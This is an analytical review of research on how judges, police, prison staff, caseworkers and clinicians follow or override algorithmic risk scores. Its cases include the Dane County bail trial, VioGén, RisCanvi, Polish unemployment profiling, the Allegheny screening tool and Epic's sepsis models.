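Kentucky and Virginia changed their rules for everyone at once, so researchers had to estimate what judges would otherwise have done. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail decisions, which let researchers compare similar cases with and without the score in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. They gave the judge a printout with the scores, the supporting facts and a recommendation if the case number ended in an even digit, and no printout if it ended in an odd one. The published analyses use 1,891 first arrests from the first year.

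The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job, family and time in the area. The main choice was between a signature bond (a signed promise to return) and cash bail.

Imai and colleagues found that showing judges the PSA had little overall effect on their decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis, includes the counts behind that average. The table gives the share of defendants from whom the judge required cash.

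| Recommendation | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

The printout led the judge to set about 21 fewer cash bails in cases where it recommended leniency and about 28 more where it recommended cash. These changes nearly cancel out, so someone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the judge had disregarded the printout.

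The table also shows that an adherence figure repeated in secondary accounts is wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put adherence at 70% when the judge saw the recommendation. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, the judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% with the printout. Much of even the lower rate would be expected by chance, since the judge and the PSA would have agreed in about 57% of cases if each had picked people for cash bail at random, at their actual rates.

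Chance alone would rarely produce a gain as large as 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). If the judge only ever moved towards the recommendation, the printout changed the decision in roughly 19% of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed with it. In the other 81%, the judge received the recommendation and departed from it anyway.

### One judge or several?

Accounts of the trial differ on how many judges took part. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write of "judges", while Raji and Liu treated the trial as having only one. Imai and colleagues never state a number, but they describe giving the PSA to "a judge who makes an initial release decision", and in their appendix "the judge" decides all 1,891 cases on 274 dates. There was probably only one judge.

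The trial's margin of error, if correct, covers how the results might differ for other defendants before the same judge, but not how a different judge would have behaved. A judge with long experience and a settled view of bail might make little use of the risk score, while a new judge might rely on it.

It also remains unclear whether, as Raji and Liu worry, seeing the PSA in some cases changes a judge's decisions in others. Imai and colleagues tested for such an effect from one court date to the next and found no sign of one (p = 0.71). In their simulation, however, the test had a good chance of detecting only a strong effect, one that multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7.

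### Did the printout reduce mistakes?

Ben-Michael and colleagues consider two kinds of mistake. A judge may accept a signature from someone who then commits a crime or misses court, or require cash from someone who would have done neither if released on a signature alone. Nobody can observe the second kind, so its frequency in either group is unknown.

But we can work out the difference between the groups. Because printouts were assigned to cases at random, the share of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. Each of these people either got a signature bond and behaved well, which we can observe, or faced cash bail needlessly. If the share with the first outcome is one percentage point higher in one group, the share with the second must be one point lower.

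According to the counts in Imai and colleagues' paper, 52.4% of defendants in cases without the printout got a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 53.1% in cases with it. Needless cash bail therefore fell by 0.7 points. Signature bonds followed by a new crime also fell, from 22.4% to 21.3% of defendants, so the two kinds of mistake together fell by a little under two points. The same calculation gives a rise in mistakes of just under one point if the outcome is a missed court date, and of two points if it is a violent crime.

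Ben-Michael and colleagues correctly conclude that the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. But the raw counts have a margin of error of about five to seven percentage points in either direction, depending on the outcome, so the printout could have prevented or caused a few mistakes in every hundred cases without the trial detecting it.

Following the scores may also have offered little benefit. Imai and colleagues estimate that 67% of defendants would have come to court whatever the judge decided, and that 20% would have missed a date even with a large cash bail, so the choice of bail affected attendance for only about 13%. The estimate assumes that the recorded facts cover everything relevant that the judge knew. That is probably not quite true, although the researchers got similar results when they relaxed the assumption. For the other 87%, a better prediction could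 have spared some people unnecessary cash bail, but it could not have improved attendance.

The trial also gave weaker evidence about particular groups. The judge required cash from 16% of women with the printout, compared with 21% without it, and appeared to become harsher with men at higher risk of violence. The gap between men and women therefore seemed to widen. Imai and colleagues call the results for women suggestive, since only 400 of the defendants were women. They found no clear effect on differences between white and non-white men.

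### Was the judge right to disagree?

The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 284 of the cases where he or she had not seen it, and the recommendation was harsher in 195 of those.

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the recommendation alone, but researchers can work out part of what would have happened. When the judge accepted a signature and the recommendation was for cash, the defendant's behavior shows which of the two was mistaken. The cases where the judge required cash and the recommendation was for a signature can't be checked this way, but there were only 89 of them in the group without printouts, and researchers can calculate the result under the best and worst assumptions about them. When the outcome measured was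 a missed court date or a violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that always following the recommendation would have led to significantly more mistakes than the judge made. Most of the extra mistakes would have been needless demands for cash.

In Dane County, overrides seem to have led to better decisions than strict adherence would have, but this result depends heavily on how the researchers weighted mistakes. They treated a needless cash bail as exactly as bad as a new crime. By that standard, a court should require cash only from people who are more likely than not to offend, and very few people are. In Pennington County, even among people with the highest new-arrest score, about half were not arrested again. A tool that recommends cash for a third of defendants will therefore look bad under equal weights, however well it ranks them by risk.

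When Imai and colleagues varied the weights, the judge's decisions remained preferable to the PSA's recommendations unless a new crime or a missed court date was treated as much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision. Many officials would weigh them that way, at least for violent crime. Kentucky's judges had a similar disagreement with their legislature, although the recommendation there was more lenient than the judges, while in Dane County it was harsher. In both places, a large part of the disagreement was over how much risk to tolerate.

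### What else does a judge go by?

When judges receive a risk score, other people in the courtroom are already telling them what to do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study by Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konecni in which judges said they set bail by weighing the charge, the criminal record, employment and local ties, but in practice relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a 2001 experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, a rule using only two factors best described how 75.5% of participants decided bail. Dhami later found the same pattern in the records of two British courts.

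A judge who decides in a few minutes based on two cues is unlikely to give much weight to a third. She may disregard the score even if she doesn't distrust it. If the score agrees with the prosecutor, it doesn't change her decision. If it disagrees, she has to weigh a number against a familiar person in the room, and she may side with the prosecutor. This might also explain why Virginia's tool lost influence, since judges can return to old habits once a tool is no longer new, although nobody has shown that this was the cause.

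Events unrelated to the case can also influence judges. Albright mentions a finding by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang that judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. The arrest doesn't change the present defendant's risk, but it reminds the judge of what can follow a lenient decision. This fits the blame model, and it would produce a cluster of harsh overrides that no feature of the cases could explain.

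Albright cites ethnographic work in courts by Angèle Christin and Dasha Pruss on a "decoupling" between how institutions expect people to use algorithms and how people actually use them. For example, every case file can contain a risk score even though the judge decides without using it.

People who aren't judges also depart from risk scores. In a 2019 experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would reoffend, then showed them an algorithm's advice. The participants changed their prediction in 7% of cases. In another 2019 experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that people with a risk score predicted more accurately than people without one, but less accurately than the score alone. These participants had no caseload, voters or prosecutor to contend with, so legal culture can't fully explain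 overrides.

### Which judges improve on the score?

The Dane County evidence suggests that a judge can do better than a recommendation, but the best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm favors the algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues built a machine-learning model of defendants' risk and compared its estimates with real bail decisions. Judges released people with an estimated risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. The additional people whom stricter judges detained came from the whole range of risk rather than from the top.

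Judges tended to err by releasing high-risk people whose current charge was minor and detaining low-risk people whose current charge was serious. In simulations, following the model instead would have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%.

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the judges rather than to predict crime, and it did better than the judges themselves. The model captures what judges usually do with a given sort of defendant and leaves out whatever varies from one hearing to the next. Its better performance suggests that when judges depart from their usual practice in individual cases, much of the variation is noise.

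The two sets of results are compatible. Kleinberg and colleagues' model was far more elaborate than the PSA, so a judge might do worse than the model and still do better than the PSA. Kleinberg and colleagues also held either crime or the number of detained people constant, so their model could outperform judges only by better choosing whom to detain. In Dane County, a recommendation could do worse than a judge's decision simply because it was stricter.

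Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed Kleinberg and colleagues' data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing these judges' decisions with a model's in the kinds of case where they went wrong would have improved results. The benefit of replacing all human decisions was less clear and depended on how one weighed jail against crime.

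These studies compare judges with models that the judges never saw. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied overrides directly in a 2025 study, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. They used courts that assign cases to judges at random. Random assignment matters because a judge with easy cases would otherwise look skilful whatever she did. It also allows the comparison of strict and lenient judges described earlier.

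A fair test must also compare the judge and the algorithm at the same number of releases, because otherwise any judge could beat the algorithm by detaining almost everybody. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 16 of those 80 miss court or reoffend. If only 12 of the 80 defendants the algorithm rated lowest-risk would have done so, her overrides did harm. If 20 would have, she knew something useful.

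A minority of the judges beat the algorithm. To find out how, the researchers collected facts that it did not use, including whether the defendant was homeless or lived in another state, whether the offence had aggravating features, and what the pretrial officer had recommended. They then included these facts in a model trained to predict the decisions of each group of judges. The facts improved the predictions for the successful judges but worsened them for the unsuccessful ones. This suggests that the successful judges responded consistently to the file, while the others responded to something else or followed no stable pattern.

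The two groups also paid attention to different things. The successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating features or who faced a charge of violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state. An out-of-state address did little to predict misconduct, though it may seem like an obvious reason to fear that someone won't come back.

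Both groups could have defended their overrides by saying that they knew something the algorithm didn't. This was true of both, but the extra information was useful to only one group. A written reason such as "lives out of state" would seem sensible to a supervisor, who would need data on many earlier cases to see that it was a poor one. However, the study included only 62 judges, few of whom were in the better group, so different cues could turn out to be useful or useless elsewhere.

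### Are the effects really modest?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They cite the frequent overrides, the null result in Dane County and the decline in Virginia. The finding on over-reliance matters to lawyers who fear that judges will rubber-stamp the scores.

Kentucky's results do not fit well with Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's claim that the effects are modest. Albright's study, which their review does not cite, found that lenient bail increased by about half across most of the state's defendants. In 2019, a review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 studies and found a reduction in incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this reduction small, but if 40% of people would have been locked up without a risk tool, that ratio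 would lower the figure to about 30%. The quality of the studies is a better reason to doubt the estimate. More than half had a serious risk of bias, and many simply compared a court before and after it adopted a tool, when other reforms may have been introduced at the same time.

The size of the effect seems to depend on what the institution does with the score. Kentucky's legislature publicly recommended the same action for nine in ten defendants, and that action was far from what judges had been doing. In Dane County, the recommendation matched the judge's unaided decision in 70% of cases, so there was much less for it to change. An average across such places is a poor guide to what a county should expect from its own arrangement.

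Frequent overrides rule out only the most extreme over-reliance, in which judges follow the score every time. They don't show that judges examined the cases in which they agreed with the score. A judge could reject a third of recommendations based on the prosecutor's view, accept the rest without reading them, and have a similar adherence rate to a judge who weighed every one.

A small average effect can also hide larger changes in individual decisions, because opposite changes can cancel out, as they did in Dane County. Ben-Michael and colleagues judged the cash bail recommendations there to be too harsh overall, so judges probably imposed cash bail on some defendants by deferring to poor recommendations.

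Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and from a handful of tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge this and add that they chose their studies through targeted searches and their own knowledge of the field, not an exhaustive search. American judges who set bail often face elections, hear prosecutors' views, and use point-scoring tools simple enough to second-guess. A career judge whose superiors review her decisions, using a more opaque and more accurate model, might find it much harder to depart from the score.

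## When do police, prison and welfare staff follow a score?

Spanish police officers reportedly keep the computer's risk level in 95% of domestic-violence cases. An official in Catalonia gives a similar figure for prison staff, and Polish job centres once accepted a computer's classification of unemployed people 99.4% of the time. Judges departed from the recommendation more often, in about a quarter of cases in Dane County and more than half in Kentucky. The police, prison and job-centre staff might be more deferential than judges, but they also answer the questions that produce the score, so they may agree with it because they have already shaped it.

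### VioGén: the officer who fills in the form

Spain's Interior Ministry uses a system called VioGén to assess and protect women who have suffered domestic violence. Police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments by January 2025, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the order that sets the current rules. An updated platform, VioGén-2, was introduced in October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure to the dynamics* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory. The current rules took effect in mid-2025.

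The officer investigating the complaint fills in a standard form, marking each risk indicator "yes", "no" or "don't know". She should check the victim's account against other sources, such as witnesses and documents. A fixed formula turns her answers into one of four risk levels: low, medium, high or extreme. She must complete the form before the victim leaves the police station, so that protection can start at once. She can redo it as often as necessary until she sends the file to court, within a limit of 72 hours, and only the last version counts.

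The officer can raise the risk level if she sees signs of danger that the form doesn't cover, but the rules don't allow her to lower it. A judge and a prosecutor receive a report with the level and all her answers. If the level is medium or above, police reassess the case within 15 days.

AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study and also describes the override as a power to raise the level. A rule that lets officers raise the level but not lower it pushes up the adherence rate, whatever they think. Suppose officers disagree with the level in 20% of cases and consider it too high in half of those. Even if they raised every level they considered too low, they would change only 10% of levels, and adherence would be 90%.

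Raising a case's risk level also creates work. Each level carries compulsory protective measures, and after the first reassessment police must review medium-risk cases within 30 days, high-risk cases within seven and extreme cases within 72 hours. An officer who moves a case from medium to high therefore commits her force to about four times as many reviews. But if she fears that the man will attack again, she has a strong reason to raise the level, because if he did, she would have to explain why she left it at medium, although she could reply that the software had assigned that level.

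*Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, treats the 95% adherence rate as evidence that police leave the decision to an algorithm. Martínez Cristóbal, of Rey Juan Carlos University, argues that automation bias has led professionals using VioGén and RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, to disregard their own judgement. The adherence rate can't establish either claim, because an officer who has heard the complaint and marked the indicators may already expect the risk level that appears on her screen.

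She could also change her answers. If the form gives "medium" and she expected "high", she can reconsider a doubtful indicator and complete the form again, and the final record will show that she accepted the computer's level. Changing answers is the only way an officer can lower a level she thinks is too high. Officially, officers repeat the form to replace "don't know" answers with facts, and it is unclear how often they do it to reach a level they already had in mind. An interviewee in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* said there were no good answers about how police use the tool.

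The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the government had released no comprehensive figures on VioGén's effectiveness and had refused an outside audit of the algorithm. Eticas studied the system from outside instead, partly through interviews. Ministry sources dismissed its report because it drew on only 31 interviews, according to an elDiario.es article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The small sample is a fair objection to Eticas's own percentages, such as its finding that 35% of the women knew their risk score. The 95% figure came from the older study, so the objection doesn't affect it, but it predates both the new platform and the current four levels.

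The new rules do add one possible check by requiring police to tell the victim her risk level and the main indicators behind it, so she can object if an answer is wrong.

### RisCanvi: agreeing with a level is not granting leave

Catalonia's prisons use the RisCanvi algorithm to help decide on temporary leave, transfers and parole. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* describes how psychologists, criminologists, social workers and educators interview each prisoner at least every six months and enter their findings. Most prisoners start with a 10-item screening form, but violent offenders go straight to the full 43-item version. The software rates the risk of five outcomes, including violent reoffending, self-harm and breaking the terms of leave. Of about 750 daily users, 100 are "validators", who decide whether the risk level fits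 the information their colleagues entered.

Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, estimates that validators confirm the algorithm's risk level 95% of the time. They might agree so often because they defer to the algorithm, or because they are checking a formula against the same answers that went into it.

Staff could confirm every risk level and still decide about leave on other grounds because, according to Camps, a low level doesn't guarantee release and a high one doesn't prevent it. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the tool's influence on who leaves prison from how often staff confirm its levels. That influence could still be large. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, calls it the centrepiece of the process that leads to a parole petition. He also reports that it tends to be more lenient than human experts. If so, deferring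 to it would probably lead to more releases.

An official report from 2014 gives some idea of the accuracy of the ratings staff agree with. Of the prisoners who reoffended, 77% had a medium or high rating, as did 43% of those who did not. Because few people reoffended, more than four in five of those with a medium or high rating did not reoffend. Eticas puts this last proportion at 42.7% for violent offences, but that is probably the share of non-reoffenders who had a medium or high rating. The report covered only 410 prisoners, all granted temporary release in 2010.

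RisCanvi has since changed. Euronews (2024) describes an audit by the firm Dribia, which used ministry data from 2015 to 2020 and found no serious bias by age, gender or nationality. However, the algorithm failed to rate prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison as likely to reoffend. A validator could correct for this only if she noticed the pattern herself. According to Castillo Ocaranza, RisCanvi has been in use for about 15 years. The European Union's AI Act classes it as high-risk.

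### Poland: following a result that seems wrong

Polish job centres used a profiling tool from 2014 to 2019 to decide what help each unemployed person could get. A caseworker interviewed the person and typed the answers into an electronic questionnaire, which also drew some facts from the job centre's database. The software added up points and proposed one of three profiles. People in profile I were mostly offered vacancies, those in profile II could get the widest range of help, such as training or subsidised work, and those in profile III could get very little. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, about a third of unemployed people were in profile III and had no right to appeal.

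Caseworkers could change a profile if they entered a justification. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) analysed ministry data in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?") and found that caseworkers accepted 99.4% of profiles in the first half-year. Just over half of caseworkers never corrected a profile, and in about a third of job centres no one did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think corrections probably became more common later, although the 99.4% figure is often used to describe the whole scheme.

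In a 2019 survey of one caseworker in each of 190 job centres, only 18% said they always corrected a profile that seemed wrong, and 40% said they usually did. The rest said they corrected it about half the time (9%), usually left it alone (24%) or never corrected it (9%).

A third of these caseworkers usually let a profile stand when they believed it was wrong. They had weighed the result and disagreed with it, so they weren't deferring to it. The survey answers don't show why they let it stand. Caseworkers may have lacked time to write a justification. The researchers learned unofficially that the ministry had introduced profiling partly to cope with staff shortages. Caseworkers may also have worried that a manager would question the change.

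The survey makes the 99.4% harder to interpret. If caseworkers in 2014 corrected at least half of the profiles they thought wrong, they disagreed with at most about 1.2% of all profiles. Perhaps they agreed with nearly all of them, or perhaps they were more reluctant to make corrections when the tool was new. They may also have altered an answer when they disliked the result, which would leave no correction in the records. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues concluded that the data on unemployed people were unreliable. Altered answers could explain this, but so could ordinary mistakes or a poorly designed questionnaire.

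The government abandoned the tool after losing a case in Poland's Constitutional Tribunal. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reported that it would be gone by December 2019.

### Allegheny County: overriding a flag takes two people

Staff on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline supply little of the information used to calculate the risk score. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool takes hundreds of items from government databases, including records on past welfare contact, criminal justice and behavioural health. In the period that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, one model estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home, and another estimated the chance of a further call about the child. Staff saw the higher of the two scores or, if the call concerned several children, the highest score for any of them.

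A score of 18 or more out of 20 for removal triggered a "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the county should investigate. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) describe how a call screener gathers information, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Despite the name "mandatory", the supervisor is free to close a flagged case, but must go through an override process to do so. Staff closed about a third of flagged cases.

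Staff investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the county adopted the tool, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it could. But they investigated more of the calls with the highest scores and fewer of those with low or moderate scores. With a fixed number of investigators, following one more flag means closing another case, which may be part of why staff overrode so many flags.

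The software fault described earlier shows that staff did not rely entirely on the scores they saw. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the calculation left out parts of a family's history. Most displayed scores were still close to the correct ones, but some cases that should have had a flag did not get one. Staff investigated these cases about as often as cases with a flag, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

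This result suggests that the flag itself did not cause the whole rise, from 58% to 71%, in investigations of cases that qualified for one. If it had, the rate for cases that lost their flag through the fault should have stayed nearer 58%. The two groups may have differed, since the fault affected families with particular kinds of history, and screeners can easily see a long history in the records. The tool may also have led staff to examine those records more closely in general.

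Staff were better at spotting risk that the score had missed than at spotting false alarms. There was little sign that they corrected scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Fear of blame could explain this pattern, because closing a dangerous case does a screener more harm than investigating a safe one. A simpler explanation is that a record of past abuse stands out when the score is low, but when the score is too high, there may be nothing in the file that stands out.

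Investigators' later decisions suggest that staff were often sensible to depart from the score. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, investigators opened a case or provided services for more than half of the families they visited, compared with 15% for other families in that range. After the tool was introduced, the share of all investigations that led to no services also fell from 63% to 56%. Neither figure is an independent test of who was right, because the investigators worked for the same agency and could have been swayed by the same family history. It is also unknown what investigators would have found in the cases that staff closed.

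De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff were helped to catch errors by having access to the call and the original records, and by having learned to screen calls before the tool existed. A screener hired later might not know how to read the records without a score. Their data end in 2017, so they can't show whether such screeners would catch as many errors.

### What staff said about pressure

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors, after the tool had been in use for about five years. They found that how far staff relied on it depended partly on organisational pressures and incentives, information about the family that the model lacked, and staff's opinions about what the tool did well or badly. Staff also saw a mismatch between its predictions and their task, because a screener must decide whether the current allegation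 needs a visit, while the model estimates whether a child will later be removed from home.

Some supervisors may therefore leave a flag in place because of what they think their managers want, and the files that De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed would not show this. Interviews with 13 people in one office can identify such pressure but not measure how many decisions it changed. Child-welfare agencies also differ in how they respond to scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that staff in Colorado, where teams screen calls together, mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range.

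### Did overrides widen racial gaps?

In Kentucky, overrides widened racial gaps in bail. A paper by Albright, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more closely.

They found no such pattern in Allegheny County. After the tool's introduction, the share of calls that staff investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among cases that qualified for a flag, the share rose for both groups, and a little more for white children. Staff were no more likely to investigate these cases in poor neighbourhoods than in richer ones.

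De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the tool did not clearly reduce or worsen disparities. Their comparison tests only whether staff treated similar scores differently. The scores themselves may be too high for Black families if the databases contain more about them because agencies have watched them more closely. Staff who followed every score equally would then pass the error on, while overrides could narrow the disparities. Eiermann and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues, based partly on interviews with caseworkers, as an example of staff who treat such tools as flawed and use local knowledge to compensate. Whether this narrows disparities depends on which families they make allowances for.

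### Why do these agencies look so different from courts?

*How context matters* (2025) notes that research on why staff fail to correct automated decisions has focused on cognitive limitations. Police, prisons and welfare agencies also differ in ways that could explain why some staff follow scores and others ignore them.

| Setting | Who supplies the answers or records | What an override takes | What the rate counts | Adherence rate |
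|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén | The officer who can override | Signs of danger not on the form; upward only | Risk levels left unchanged | 95% (2014 study) |
| RisCanvi | Prison staff | A validator's disagreement | Risk levels confirmed | 95% or more (official's estimate) |
| Polish profiling | The caseworker who can override | A justification entered in the system | Profiles accepted | 99.4% (first half-year) |
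| Allegheny, flagged calls | Mostly government databases | A supervisor's approval | Calls investigated | 66% |
| Dane County | Court staff, from records | A different order by the judge | Bail decisions that match | 75.5% |
| Kentucky | A pretrial officer | A brief spoken reason | Lenient bail where recommended | About 46% |

Neither the difficulty of overriding nor time pressure explains the pattern by itself. Allegheny County staff overrode a third of flags despite having one of the most demanding procedures in the table, while Polish caseworkers, who only had to enter a justification, hardly ever overrode the algorithm. Kentucky's judges decided in a few minutes and departed from most recommendations, whereas Catalan prison staff review each prisoner at least every six months and reportedly confirm nearly every risk level.

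A better explanation is who answers the questions. Adherence is above 90% wherever the staff who assess the case also supply the answers, and much lower where the facts come from databases or from someone else. Staff who supply the answers can put their judgement into the score before it appears, so they have less reason to override it afterwards. The rates also cover different kinds of decision, and agreeing that a prisoner is "high risk" commits an institution to less than deciding to investigate a family or jail a defendant. That difference can't fully explain the rates, though, because adherence was also high in Spain, where a risk level triggers compulsory protection, and in Poland, where a person's profile largely settled what help they could get.

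Other differences are hard to separate from these. Judges have more independence than police officers or caseworkers, and they hear lawyers argue for a different outcome. The high rates all come from Europe and the lower ones from the United States, and none of the high rates is both recent and independently checked. We also can't tell from these rates how staff would have decided without the score. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) tested how a machine-learning version of RisCanvi affected people's predictions of violent reoffending, but its participants were not making real decisions about leave or parole.

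Spain could test one of these explanations fairly cheaply. If VioGén keeps the earlier versions of each form, researchers could check whether officers change their answers after seeing the risk level, and whether those changes follow new evidence or only move the case across a threshold. A trial could also have one officer fill in the form and another, who hasn't seen the answers, decide whether the level is right. If overrides then became much more common, much of the 95% agreement rate would be due to the same officer filling in the form and judging the result.

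## Why do clinicians act on some risk scores and ignore others?

In 2023, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from their sepsis software, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. At five Johns Hopkins hospitals, clinicians answered 89% of the alerts from a different sepsis tool. In experiments with X-rays and mammograms, by contrast, many doctors accepted an algorithm's suggestion when it was wrong, even though they had the image in front of them.

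### From the score to the bedside

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Prompt antibiotics reduce the risk of death, so many hospitals run software that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results and medical history. Similar scores predict "deterioration", which usually means an unplanned move to intensive care or death on an ordinary ward.

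If a surgical patient's pulse rises overnight and a blood test comes back abnormal, her sepsis risk score may cross the hospital's threshold for an alert. The alert might go to her nurse, who can't prescribe antibiotics, to a doctor who is busy with another patient, or to a nurse in another building whose only job is to check alerts. Whoever receives it has to open her record, decide whether sepsis is plausible, and get someone with the necessary authority to order blood cultures and antibiotics or find her a bed in intensive care. If any of these steps fails, she gets the same care she would have had without the score.

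Unlike a judge, who must still decide on bail after receiving a risk score, a nurse can close an alert and carry on with her round. Ignoring the alert is therefore easiest unless the hospital requires someone to respond.

An accurate alert can fail to change patients' outcomes. The review *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a randomised trial with 19,116 patients at one American hospital. The software identified patients who were at high risk of dying or needing intensive care, and for half the trial's patients it sent the alerts to a nurse manager in real time. Flagged patients in that group went to intensive care and died about as often as flagged patients in the control group.

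### How a good score produces mostly false alarms

Epic, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, also sells them a sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version on 227,091 visits and admissions at four health systems. The model did best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where its AUC was 0.92, far above the 0.55 to 0.63 of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County.

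The researchers set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At MetroHealth it then wrongly flagged about 4% of the other patients. Only 1.8% of the patients in the analysis developed sepsis. In 10,000 such patients, we would expect roughly these numbers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 108 | 72 | 180 |
| No sepsis | 393 | 9,427 | 9,820 |
| Total | 501 | 9,499 | 10,000 |

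Only 108 of the 501 flagged patients, or 22%, have sepsis. (Wong and colleagues report 20%, based on unrounded data.) The model wrongly flags a small share of patients without sepsis, but there are so many of these patients that the false alarms outnumber the sepsis cases it finds.

If 20% of patients had sepsis and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 1,200 patients correctly and 320 wrongly, so 79% of flags would be right. That rate is realistic for some hospitals. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, a study of Duke University Hospital's sepsis programme, reports that over 20% of adults admitted through the emergency department develop sepsis by the hospital's own definition. Rates differ between hospitals partly because their patients differ and partly because some hospitals define sepsis more broadly. A hospital with a broad definition will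 count fewer of its alerts as false.

These figures count each patient once, but the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, and the same patient's score can cross the threshold many times. Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold and found that staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 such scores for each one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

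People who receive many alerts that need no action pay less attention to the next one, which hospital staff call alert fatigue. This is partly a sensible response to the odds. Suppose checking a sepsis alert takes five minutes. If one alert in five is real, a doctor spends 25 minutes for each case she finds, which most doctors would accept. If one in 35 is real, she spends nearly three hours. If she had already suspected sepsis in half of the real cases, she spends nearly six hours for each new case the alerts bring to her attention.

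### Two versions of the Epic model

That last problem was severe in the first version of Epic's model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63. It raised alerts for 18% of admissions but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Of the 843 it flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in good time. Staff would have had to review about 38 flagged admissions to find one patient whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

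*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs elsewhere ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic's own figures were better than Michigan's, partly because the company identified sepsis from billing codes. A Michigan researcher said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and not useful to doctors, although its analysis wasn't wrong.

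The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could give a high score to a patient whose doctor had already begun treatment. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's success rate fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Adherence to an alert will be high if it mostly repeats what doctors already think, but the alert will have little influence on what they do.

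The second version of the model reduced some of these weaknesses in the 2026 results. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 overall, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. At the typical site, its correct flags came a few hours before that sign. At the same sensitivity, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis rose from 7–14% with the old model to 13–26% with the new one.

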